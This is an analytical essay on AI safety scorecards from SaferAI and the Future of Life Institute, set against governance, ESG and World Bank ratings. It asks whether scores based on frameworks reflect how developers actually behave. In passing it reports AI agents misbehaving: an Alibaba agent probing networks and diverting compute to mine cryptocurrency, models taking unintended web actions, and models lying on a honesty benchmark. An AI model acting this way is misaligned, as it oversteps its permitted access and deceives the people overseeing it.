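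- **Google** released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 the same month. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.
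- **xAI** published a rule in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

OpenAI's explanation is the least reassuring. If a safeguard depends on an ability that the company can't measure, the company can always say that the condition has not been met. Google's later statement may be true, but outsiders can't tell because Google did not publish the additional tests at the time. xAI's excuse is weak because a model that writes and runs code has more opportunity to cause damage by deceiving its user than one that only chats.

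SaferAI scored these three companies at 33%, 20% and 16%, so a higher framework score has not protected a developer from this kind of accusation. But counting accusations is a poor way to rank them. xAI's breach is the clearest of the three mainly because xAI set a number. If it had promised to deploy only "appropriately honest" models, Gallagher would have had little basis for alleging a breach. SaferAI gives more points for specific text, which also makes lapses easier to detect, so better frameworks may seem to produce more breaches.

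xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49% on MASK, just under the limit. In the results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 48.3%. Two results so close to the limit might be a coincidence, or xAI might have trained its models until they passed and then stopped, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Even so, a model that lies 48% of the time is better than one that lies 72% of the time, and the published limit may have contributed to the change. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8% in the institute's results. It would have failed xAI's test, but Google has not been accused of breaking a rule on MASK.

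Gallagher's fourth example is Anthropic, which she accuses of changing its rules rather than breaking them. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in full compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for California law, because the company made that document easy to comply with. A company can keep all its promises by making very few, so its compliance record means little unless we also know how demanding those promises were.

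These are allegations from a watchdog, and nobody with inside access has published a ruling on them. They cover companies that attract a lot of scrutiny. Smaller developers such as Magic and Naver may have followed their frameworks perfectly, or nobody may have checked whether they did. There is also some evidence on the other side, such as Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's framework pushed several teams to build and maintain its jailbreak defences.

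### Whistleblowing policies and how companies treat critics

Employees are often the only people who can see that a developer is ignoring its framework, so how it treats those who complain is an important part of its conduct. The Future of Life Institute scores each company's written policy on such complaints and examines its record separately. The policy score is out of 10 and based on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company forbids retaliation. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five companies each got 1 or less.

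Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies, and were most critical of Meta. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says that she violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.

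Meta's policy gets 10 out of 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits. But it gets zero on whether it states that such agreements can't stop people from raising safety concerns, while Google's gets 9 and OpenAI's 7. That omission was a warning sign of Meta's later conduct, but the average across all 29 points hid it. Readers who want to predict how a company will behave may learn more from one well-chosen criterion than from the overall score.

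The other cases are more ambiguous. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A Google DeepMind engineer says Google sacked him for protesting against its military work, but Google disputes this. A British judge rejected another Google employee's claim that the company had punished her for whistleblowing. In 2021, Alibaba dismissed a woman who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. None of these cases involves an employee reporting a breach of a safety framework, and a handful of contested cases can't show how a company usually treats such reports.

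DeepSeek and Z.ai have no public whistleblowing policy and no reported cases of retaliation. The lack of reported cases does not show that their staff feel free to speak, though some reviewers counted it slightly in their favour. Useful evidence would include how many reports a company receives, how quickly it investigates them, and whether it checks on whistleblowers afterwards. All nine developers score zero on measuring how well their reporting systems work, and on monitoring for retaliation once an investigation ends.

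Publishing a policy can still improve a company's ranking. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025 partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy and giving the index more information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. A year later Google still had not published a whistleblowing policy, but the details in its survey answers earned it a slightly higher quality score than OpenAI. OpenAI's rise in 2025 therefore reflected its openness at least as much as any better protection for its staff.

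### Incidents that developers report themselves

Openness is a bigger problem for anyone who measures safety by counting incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest framework scores, so a simple count would suggest that developers with better frameworks are more dangerous.

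The number of incidents a developer publishes depends on how many occur, how many it notices and how many it discloses. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year and publishes 9, while another has 30 and publishes 3. The safer developer appears three times worse. A scorecard that penalised each published incident would also give the safer developer a reason to publish fewer, and perhaps to search less hard for incidents.

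Reviewers can avoid some of this by judging how a company responded to an incident. The Future of Life Institute's panel did this with Alibaba. The company's researchers had disclosed in a paper that an agent probed internal networks during training and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and reviewers credited the company with handling it properly. Anthropic also won praise for reporting that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty targets, although critics wanted more technical detail.

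The same difficulty affects the grading of safety tests. OpenAI was the only developer to tell the institute how its external testing related to internal use of a model. It said external testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Reviewers rightly saw a gap in its precautions. Other developers may have the same gap, or a worse one, but avoided that criticism by not answering. OpenAI still scored highest in the domain, so its candour did not hurt it much overall.

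Finding out about incidents depends less on a company's goodwill when outsiders can discover them. Security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek never replied to them, though it secured the database within about half an hour. But what outsiders discover depends on how many people use a product and how many researchers, reporters and lawyers are looking for faults, so ChatGPT will lead to more lawsuits than a little-used model from an equally careless developer.

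A single case can sometimes reveal more about a company's decisions than a long list of incidents. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but did not alert the police, and the attacker opened a second account. The company at first said that the conversations had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised and promised to make the criteria for contacting the police more flexible. No published count of incidents shows how often OpenAI's staff give such warnings, or how often the company is right to overrule them.

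## What happened when other fields were scored on their documents?

Investors and governments were rating organisations on their documents long before anyone rated AI developers. Some of those ratings covered thousands of companies, enough for researchers to check whether the well-rated ones later behaved better. Researchers usually found a weak link or none, though some companies polluted less after a bad rating.

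### Governance ratings and accounting trouble

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, demand grew for ratings of how well companies are governed. The most visible rating came from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which also advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. ISS based its ratings on about 64 variables from public filings and company surveys, covering directors' independence, executive pay, defences against takeovers and other matters. ISS suggested in its marketing that the ratings could have helped some investors avoid the losses at Enron.

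*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested ISS and three other raters. GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) scored companies on hundreds of questions, each answered yes, no or not disclosed. Analysts at The Corporate Library avoided checklists and used their own judgement to give grades from A to F. Audit Integrity mostly searched companies' financial figures for patterns typical of fraud. The study used ratings of American companies from the end of 2005, covering between 1,565 and 6,714 companies per rater. It compared these ratings with the companies' later profits, market values and share returns, and with whether shareholders sued or the company had to correct its published accounts.

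If all four raters were measuring good governance, they should have roughly agreed on which companies had it. ISS's and GMI's ratings had a correlation of 0.48, but the correlations for the other five pairs were between −0.01 and 0.08. In those five pairs, one firm's rating of a company was almost no help in predicting the other's.

The ISS rating had virtually no ability to predict any of the outcomes. The GMI rating was the best predictor of restated accounts, but it was of little practical use. Of 1,489 companies, 108 had to restate their accounts. A model using only ordinary financial data flagged 98 companies as likely to do so, and 11 of them did. With the GMI rating added, the model flagged 240 companies and 28 of them restated, so about one flagged company in nine did so either way. An investor who greatly feared restatements might still want the longer list. However, Daines and colleagues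 built and tested the model on the same companies, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Audit Integrity's ratings did best overall. Companies it rated in the worst tenth returned about 0.86% a month less than expected for their level of risk, and the ratings also had some success predicting profits and lawsuits. Audit Integrity based its ratings mainly on financial results, which a company can't improve just by describing its board differently.

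Expert judgement did not clearly predict outcomes better than checklists. The Corporate Library also published a "best practices" score modelled on the checklist approach, but left it out of the overall grade. That score had some success in predicting restatements. The analysts' own grade had none, though it was better at predicting share returns. So expert grades like the Future of Life Institute's may not predict conduct better than a detailed rubric like SaferAI's.

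Raters could reply that the study used the wrong statistical model or outcomes, and Daines and colleagues accept that possibility. Restatements are hard to interpret because a company needs reasonably good controls to discover that its accounts were wrong. Investors may also have bought the ratings mainly for the underlying data, which is expensive to collect.

Company directors still took the ratings seriously. In a survey, they ranked ISS third among the groups that most influenced their boards, and they treated a low governance rating as a reason to watch management more closely. Anecdotally, some managers changed their practices to score higher. But ISS made little use of its own rating. A large rise of 28.5 percentile points in a company's rating was associated with an increase of only about 6 percentage points in the chance that ISS would support a proposal at the company's shareholder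 meeting. Gow advised the raters' clients not to "pay for this stuff," as Gwynne reports in *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*.

### Six provisions out of 24

Academics had built simpler governance indexes by counting provisions. A well-known one from 2003 gave equal weight to 24 provisions, mostly defences that protect managers from a takeover. Companies with fewer of these defences had higher share returns in the 1990s.

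Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, investigated which of the 24 were responsible. They settled on six:

- staggered boards, where shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year
- poison pills, which make a hostile takeover very expensive
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs in a takeover
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
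- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger
- the same requirement for changes to the company's charter.

Companies with more of these six provisions had lower market values and, between 1990 and 2003, worse share returns. The six accounted for all of the link that earlier researchers had found. Bebchuk and colleagues found no evidence that the other eighteen provisions harmed value or returns.

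A company could therefore have got three-quarters of the way to a perfect score on the original index by dropping those eighteen provisions, with no detectable benefit to its shareholders. SaferAI's 65 criteria may contain a similar mix of items that matter and items that don't. SaferAI weights them by its view of good risk management, not by evidence about which ones are associated with fewer accidents.

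Even the six provisions are still disputed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) presents new evidence against studies that rely on such indexes, particularly this one, and challenges the idea that good governance simply means stronger shareholder rights. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a company with a falling share price has more reason to adopt takeover defences. Researchers could not settle which clauses mattered even with well over a decade of share prices, and nobody has anything comparable for safety frameworks.

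### Scores that rose with disclosure

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Fund managers use them to pick shares for funds they sell as socially responsible. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, compared the companies held by 147 such American funds between 2010 and 2018 with those held by 2,428 ordinary funds run by the same financial institutions over that period.

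The companies in ESG funds had higher ESG scores than those in ordinary funds, but they broke labour and environmental laws more often and paid more in fines. The share that published their direct carbon emissions was about nine percentage points higher. Their direct emissions per dollar of revenue were about the same, however, and their wider indirect emissions, which include those of suppliers, were higher.

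To explain this, Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined what predicted the scores from two leading raters, KLD and Asset4, using roughly 9,000 annual company observations for each. They measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score that counts how much a company reveals without judging the content. A 10-point increase in that score was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points in a company's Asset4 score, and publishing its direct emissions was associated with another 3.9 points. The amount it emitted and the penalties it paid for breaking federal laws made no detectable difference.

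These results come from comparing each company with itself in other years. A company's score did not fall when it paid more in penalties, but a persistent offender could still have scored lower than its competitors throughout. The comparison of funds is some evidence against that possibility, because the companies with higher scores in that comparison had worse legal records.

The raters' best reply is that they never set out to measure good behaviour. MSCI, which owns the KLD ratings, says its ESG ratings are partly meant to measure how resilient a company is to the ESG risks that matter in its industry. A company can break labour laws and remain financially resilient. Raghunandan and Rajgopal answer with what the funds told their customers. They read the prospectuses of the 25 largest funds, which held 97% of the money in the sample, and found that 22 gave ESG issues as reasons to buy or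 avoid shares without mentioning financial consequences. This is a good answer to the fund managers, but a rater can still say that investors misused its scores.

AI scorecards can be misused in the same way, as Semafor's reading of SaferAI's scores showed. The Future of Life Institute's index is probably more prone to the bias towards disclosure than SaferAI's ratings are, because the index counts a wide range of published material and survey answers. Under SaferAI's ratings, a developer can gain only by making its framework longer or more specific.

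### Polluters that improved after a bad rating

A rating can be a poor measure and still change behaviour. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied how several hundred companies responded to KLD's environmental ratings, which investors used to choose or avoid shares. They made use of KLD's expansion of its ratings to many more companies. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most strongly, especially those that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain from improving.

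*One way to tame polluters* (Chicago Booth Review, 2015) reports that companies with poor KLD ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. This is the best evidence from outside AI that scoring can improve conduct. American factories have to report their toxic releases to the government, so the improvement did not depend on what companies chose to tell KLD. The companies still produce the figures themselves, but misleading a regulator is riskier than giving a rater a flattering account. The article also describes later research suggesting that ratings affect a company's peers.

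Some of the improvement might have happened without a rating. A company that receives a bad mark after an unusually dirty year will probably emit less the next year anyway. Comparing it with unrated companies solves this problem only if those companies were equally dirty to begin with.

KLD features in both the ESG study and this one, but the results are compatible because Raghunandan and Rajgopal studied overall scores that combined many subjects, while Chatterji and Toffel studied responses to environmental ratings. KLD's environmental ratings marked companies down for problems such as substantial toxic emissions, which companies would naturally fix by polluting less. A developer can usually raise a low mark for its framework by rewriting the document. Public criticism may work as well on developers as it did on polluters, but SaferAI's criticism mostly directs them towards the text.

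### Rules on paper and business in practice

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015) explains that the index relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries because it focused on what the law required. The Bank also ran separate surveys that asked firms about their experience. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the index with these surveys in over 100 countries, looking at how long it took to get an operating permit, get a construction permit and import goods.

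Doing Business estimated that a construction permit took 210 days in the median country, but firms reported an average of 59 days. For Ecuador, the index gave 65 days for starting a business, but of 265 firms there that had obtained an operating licence, about a tenth got it within a day and another tenth waited 60 days or more.

Stricter rules also affected some firms far more than others. The legal time for a construction permit ranged from 77 to 601 days across countries. Across that range, the predicted wait rose by only 2.7 days for firms that were faster than three-quarters of the others in their country, but by 130 days for firms near the slow end. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argued in a later article, *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), that strict rules combined with weak enforcement let firms make individual deals with officials instead of following the rules.

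When a country reduced its legal waiting times, its score on the index improved, but the waiting times firms reported were as likely to go up as down. This is the study's most relevant result for AI scorecards, because it means a government could move up the ranking by changing the law without making anything quicker for firms.

*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found virtually no correlation between the Doing Business indicators and what firms in Africa reported. The gap between law and practice grew as the official burden increased, and firms paid to avoid the rules. If developers behave similarly, readers should be most suspicious of a framework's most demanding clauses, because staff have the most reason to get round them.

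Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Doing business in a deals world*, identify two assumptions behind the index: that firms get approvals by following the rules, and that officials do the required checks before approving anything. Readers who treat a framework score as a safety score make similar assumptions about a developer's staff.

The World Bank reasonably defended its index in *Enterprise Surveys versus Doing Business*, which describes the surveys and the index as complementary, with the index measuring how complex the regulations are. Reformers do need to know what the law requires. The surveys also record no waiting time for firms that gave up on getting a permit or never applied, so burdensome rules may do more damage than the surveys suggest.

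Governments cared enough about the ranking to dispute it. Kar and colleagues mention that a controversy over Chile's position led the Bank to order an external audit in 2018. The Bank abandoned the index in 2021, after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. So a scorer may come under pressure even if nobody can meet its criteria just by writing a sentence.

### How the World Bank changed its method

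The World Bank replaced Doing Business with B-READY, which scores regulation, public services and "operational efficiency", meaning how well the rules and services work together in practice. Its *General Methodology* explains that legal experts answer questionnaires about regulations and services, while most of the evidence on efficiency comes from surveys of firms. For starting a business, for example, the regulation part assesses the quality of the rules, and the efficiency part measures the time and cost of registering a firm.

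The first edition of B-READY covered 50 economies, which averaged 65.5 out of 100 for regulations and 49.7 for public services, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Gaps Hinder Business Climate in 50 Economies* (2024). The second covered 101, and Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that operational efficiency averaged 10% below regulation. Ghana scored 52 for operational efficiency and 69 for regulation. A World Bank director told MyJoyOnline that this gap affects how investors judge the country.

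These gaps are hard to interpret because the scores use different questions and units. A country might get 69 for its laws and 52 for efficiency because the efficiency questions are harder, not because it carries out its laws badly. Changes over time are more useful. Macedonia2025 reports that North Macedonia's regulations improved while its operational efficiency got worse. An index of regulations alone would have shown only the improvement.

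B-READY still gives points for reforms that exist only on paper. Each topic score is the average of the three parts, so a country that raises its regulation score by 15 points gains 5 points on that topic even if nothing changes for firms. But readers can see where the 5 points came from because the Bank reports the parts separately. A combined grade for an AI developer would hide the source of such a gain unless the scorer also reported the parts separately.

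### Who supplied the evidence, and who checked it

The ratings differed in who controlled the evidence and in whether anyone compared it with practice. The US government's star ratings for nursing homes combine evidence from inspections with evidence the homes supply themselves.

| Rating | Main evidence | Why a good rating mattered | Evidence on practice within the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS governance rating | Companies' filings and survey answers | Investors' and directors' attention | Little |
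| ESG scores | Largely companies' own disclosures | A place in ESG funds | Little effect from legal penalties |
| Doing Business | Lawyers, judges and notaries | National reputation | Little |
| B-READY | Legal experts and surveys of firms | National reputation | Firms' reported experience |
| Nursing home stars | Inspectors and the homes | Choices by residents and families | Inspections and payroll records |
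| SaferAI's framework scores | Developers' frameworks | Reputation, with unclear financial value | None |

The lawyers who supplied the Doing Business data did not work for the governments being ranked, and their account of the law could be entirely accurate. But because they were describing the law, readers could learn little from it about how long a permit took. Similarly, an AI scorecard that is independent of developers can describe their safety frameworks accurately and still give readers little information about how they manage risk.

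The nursing home ratings start from inspectors' findings, then add or remove stars for staffing and the quality of care. For years the homes reported their own staffing levels, which gave them an obvious way to gain stars without hiring anyone. Since 2018 the government has used payroll records, which a home can't inflate without leaving evidence for auditors to find. Because homes already kept these records for another purpose, the government could make one part of the rating harder to game without redesigning the whole system. Homes still report much of the data on residents' health themselves.

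It is harder to compare what each rating was worth, because nobody has estimated the monetary value of a good score from ISS or SaferAI. The best figure available is for a pledge. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research which found that signing the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment increased asset managers' inflows by 4.3%, but the ESG scores of the companies they held did not improve.

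AI developers currently seem to gain less from a good framework score than those asset managers did from signing. Few investors or customers are known to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI because of a one-point difference in SaferAI's ratings. This may be partly why developers have made so little effort to gain easy points. If insurers or government buyers required a minimum score, developers would have much more reason to game it, and the ESG record would be a better guide to what they would do.

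SaferAI's published reasoning and finer scale avoid some faults of the older ratings, such as ISS's proprietary formula and GMI's three possible answers. But scoring documents more precisely would not have solved the main problem with Doing Business, which was that firms' experience depended on things the documents did not control.

### Twelve developers and very rare harms

Researchers could expose the faults in governance ratings because there were thousands of companies and accounting failures were common. SaferAI's ratings cover only twelve published frameworks. In a sample that small, the correlation between scores and conduct has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, compared with 0.05 in a sample of 1,500 companies.

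The rarity of the harms is an even bigger obstacle. About 7% of the companies in the GMI test restated their accounts. At that rate, fewer than one of the twelve AI developers would have had a restatement, and the catastrophes that frameworks address are far rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that the six lowest-scoring developers each had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and the six highest-scoring each had a 0.5% chance. It would take more than 700 years of data to show reliably that the higher-scoring group was safer. Nobody will ever validate framework scores this way. Bebchuk and colleagues used outcomes to learn which of their 24 provisions mattered, but a framework scorer can't do the same for its 65 criteria.

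The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' preparedness for epidemics largely from public documents, is a closer parallel because it also concerns a rare disaster. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries, a few months before COVID-19 killed a larger share of their populations than in most rich countries. Researchers who corrected for undercounted deaths and differences in age found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. Earlier comparisons with reported deaths had made the index look useless or worse, because many poorer countries missed most of their COVID-19 deaths and had younger populations, who were less likely to die of the disease. The countries with the weakest health systems also produced the weakest data, and counts of AI incidents have a similar bias.

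A pandemic tests nearly every country at once, but an AI catastrophe would probably begin at one company and reveal little about the other eleven. Safety frameworks may therefore never be tested together, even belatedly.

Developers can also weaken their own frameworks, as xAI did after releasing a model that exceeded its thresholds. The companies in these other studies mostly lacked that option, since a company that breaks labour law cannot rewrite the law.

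However, the small number of AI developers makes closer scrutiny easier. The older ratings relied on checklists partly because they covered so many organisations. ISS, for example, rated more than 9,000 companies and could not have sent someone to examine each one. A scorer with twelve developers, only a few of them at the frontier, can spend weeks on a single company and ask what happened before a particular release, so it doesn't have the same reason to rely on a checklist.

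## Can a scorecard grade practice from public evidence?

Besides their frameworks, developers publish a lot of other material about safety, including model cards, research papers and blog posts. Outsiders publish benchmark results and news stories about developers and file lawsuits against them. A scorer who counts this material can give credit for what a developer has done, so adding a sentence to a framework raises the score less. But the developer still chooses much of what the scorer sees.

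### SaferAI's first edition

SaferAI took this approach in its 2024 ratings, which counted research papers and model cards as well as frameworks. It scored companies from 0 to 5 on how they identified risks, set acceptable risk levels, and reduced risks. A grade above 4 would have meant strong risk management. SaferAI left out internal governance, which affects everything else in the rating, to avoid counting the same strength twice.

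Even this wider reading could miss good practice. SaferAI suspected that some developers already privately estimated the probability of harm but didn't publish the figures because numbers seem unserious, and it couldn't credit those estimates in its ratings.

From 2025, SaferAI scored only the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues raise three objections to scoring other public evidence too, and a scorer could answer at least two of them. It could exclude one-off work by crediting only practices that appear in, say, a developer's last three model cards. It could also read the same few types of document from every company, which would reduce the advantage that large developers get from publishing more. The third objection, that model cards vary in depth, is harder to answer because a thin card may mean that the developer tested less or only that it wrote less.

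Stelling and colleagues say they put rigour ahead of scope. The drawback is that a developer's failure to keep its promises no longer affects its score. For example, xAI lost no points for releasing Grok 4 without the model card it had promised.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both have long records of safety research, scored lower in SaferAI's 2025 rating than in its 2024 rating. Anthropic fell from 2.2 out of 5 (44%) to 35%. Both companies' research had probably raised their scores under the old method. However, SaferAI also added governance to the rating, so its narrower reading may not explain the whole drop.

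Under the 2024 method, a developer could gain points by writing up work it had already done. Rewarding such write-ups is better than rewarding empty promises, because the developer must have done some work and outsiders can check or copy what it publishes. But a developer that ran ten experiments could publish only the three that went well.

### How the Future of Life Institute arrives at a grade

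The Future of Life Institute now runs the most ambitious scorecard of this kind. Its July 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests that developers or outsiders have carried out |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, incidents, privacy and military work |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The frameworks' text |
| Existential safety | 4 | Published strategies, research and internal controls |
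| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosures, voluntary pledges and lobbying |

The institute's staff collect the evidence and sort it into grading sheets, one set per domain. They also send each company a 35-question survey. For the 2026 edition, they emailed the survey on April 20 and gave the sheets to seven reviewers on June 3. Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise, using a scale that defines each grade in absolute terms. Reviewers grade each domain as a whole and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

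The Future of Life Institute's four framework indicators are SaferAI's four dimensions. In July 2025 the institute also showed its reviewers SaferAI's marks. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), its grading sheet on governance, listed SaferAI's percentage for every criterion, with totals such as 48% for Anthropic and 15% for Meta. Reviewers who see those numbers first will probably give grades close to them. For the 2026 edition the institute still used some of SaferAI's evidence but left all the scoring to its own panel, so the panel's grades are a somewhat more independent check on SaferAI's.

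Averaging six domains limits how much a developer can gain from its framework. Mistral came last with 0.33, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. If it adopted METR's template and got a B for it, its overall score would rise by only half a point, to 0.83 (a D−), even if its framework had earned nothing before. To do much better, Mistral would have to improve in domains where a new document would help less.

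### Why a clause is worth less to an expert

Using SaferAI's weights, a reader can easily calculate that adding one sentence on how often OpenAI tests its models would raise OpenAI's score by 1.1 points. Nobody can make that calculation for a panel that grades without fixed weights. A new clause might persuade two of the seven reviewers to raise their framework grades by one step, such as from C to C+. If all seven had graded the domain, the developer's overall score would rise by about 0.014, which would usually leave its letter grade unchanged.

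A reviewer can also consider how clauses depend on each other. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found that xAI had some useful thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, and they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". In a weighted sum, a developer keeps its points for thresholds even if nothing happens when a model crosses them. A reviewer can decide that thresholds without consequences are worth almost nothing. A rubric could include this rule too, but its designers would have to anticipate every such dependency.

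The sheets also help reviewers recognise text that companies had to write anyway. For each domain, they list the relevant parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law and the EU's Code of Practice. The institute offers these as background and does not base grades on them.

Experts still give some credit for easy gestures. The four developers without frameworks scored slightly higher for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". Reviewers also struggle to judge whether a practice would work, because evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world is still limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An expert can see that crossing a threshold has no consequences, but may have no better evidence than the developer on whether a given set of safeguards is enough.

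### What discretion costs

The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence, the average grades and a selection of reviewers' comments, but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Outsiders can check the evidence for errors but can't work out why a developer got a C instead of a C−. They also can't see whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D. SaferAI's readers can at least find the passage and the reasoning behind each mark they dispute.

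This matters most when companies' scores are close. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87. If one of the seven reviewers had graded Z.ai a full letter lower in one domain, its score would have fallen by about 0.024, putting it behind Alibaba Cloud. The institute's report also lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its results table and a C+ in the text.

The widely reported finding that no company scored above a C+ also depended on a small margin. Anthropic scored 2.66, and a B− starts at 2.7. A rise of 0.24 in any one domain, less than the usual step between two grades, would have given it a B−. The headlines would have been different, but few people would have thought Anthropic much safer as a result.

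Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Between the last two editions, the institute added one reviewer, Robert Trager of Oxford University, and two indicators, on serious incidents and military work. A company's grade for current harms could therefore change even if the company did nothing new. The institute says it kept its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow progress, and 35 of the 37 come from the previous edition. But because the indicators have no fixed weights, nobody can recalculate the grades without the two additions.

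The institute acknowledges that letting experts use their judgement can conflict with keeping grades consistent. It could reduce the problem by publishing the range of grades in each domain without reviewers' names. It could also have reviewers regrade a few old sheets, with company names removed where possible, to find out how much their grades change. The results might be embarrassing, but readers would learn which differences in grades to ignore.

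### Taking developers at their word

More fundamentally, the Future of Life Institute has to trust what companies report, and it finds it hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It therefore chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. It doesn't assess how much they invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, even though theft of the weights would make most of a developer's other safeguards irrelevant. The institute also admits that it may give safety culture too little credit, because culture is hard to document.

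The survey fills some gaps with questions that a company wouldn't otherwise answer in public. The 2026 questions covered each outside tester's financial ties to the company, any role in the company's governance, and any dependence on its business. Reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about testers' independence or freedom to publish. Readers could not have learned this from a vague promise of "independent testing". A company could lie in its answers, but lying about whether it paid a named testing firm is riskier than exaggerating its commitment to safety, because the testing firm knows the truth.

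Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. xAI skipped the 2026 survey and got an F overall, with a score of 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D−. If the ten indicators counted equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would have added about 0.07 to xAI's overall score, enough for a D−. But reviewers may have given the survey much less weight, and honest answers might have revealed problems that lowered xAI's grades elsewhere.

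Four more of the ten indicators concern joining or reporting to voluntary schemes. Some of these are harder for a company to accept than others. The EU's Code of Practice imposes real duties, and endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence would be awkward for a company trying to build it. Still, a scorer who wants to measure practice would do better to treat a signature as a reason to check what the company did afterwards.

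Public documents can also leave it unclear what a company has committed to. In November 2026, five months after the institute's evidence cutoff, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in AI safety. It covers models whose weights anyone can download. Three Z.ai employees contributed to it, but a scorer shouldn't treat it as Z.ai's own policy unless someone at Z.ai has to follow it before releasing a model.

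### Who chooses the tests

Test results seem harder to game than promises, but how much harder depends largely on who picks the test. For current harms, the Future of Life Institute uses TrustLLM and benchmarks from Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety. A developer can't withhold a bad result on these, though it can train its models to do well on them. One reviewer described passing such benchmarks as "basic functionality", and the institute tells readers to treat them as a minimum.

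For dangerous capabilities, the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. A weak test helps the developer, which can ask a model once for help with a cyberattack, get a refusal and report that the model showed no dangerous ability. A serious attacker would try many phrasings, give the model tools and perhaps retrain it. Testers use the term "elicitation" for such efforts to bring out a model's full abilities.

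The institute therefore has an indicator just for elicitation. Its reviewers gave the leading developers credit for testing versions of their models that don't refuse requests, and for adding software that helps a model carry out long tasks. They criticised xAI for weak elicitation and for publishing no data on whether its models can do AI research. Meta left out tests for manipulation. A good reviewer will notice missing tests like these, but only if somebody has already thought of the risk they cover. One panelist complained that the industry defines dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never discusses how it chooses them.

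### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gave weighted scores for companies' actions on catastrophic risk. It relied on one informed person's judgement, whereas the institute uses a panel. He rebuilt the site from scratch in 2025 so that readers could click on any score to see its basis. A developer would have struggled to impress him with a new clause, because he cared mainly about what the company did.

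He was happier with this structure than with the numbers. In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why the site had so many numbers. He answered that they convey a lot of real information and that more cautious alternatives would not. He also knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find where companies differ most, which is usually where the most interesting material is.

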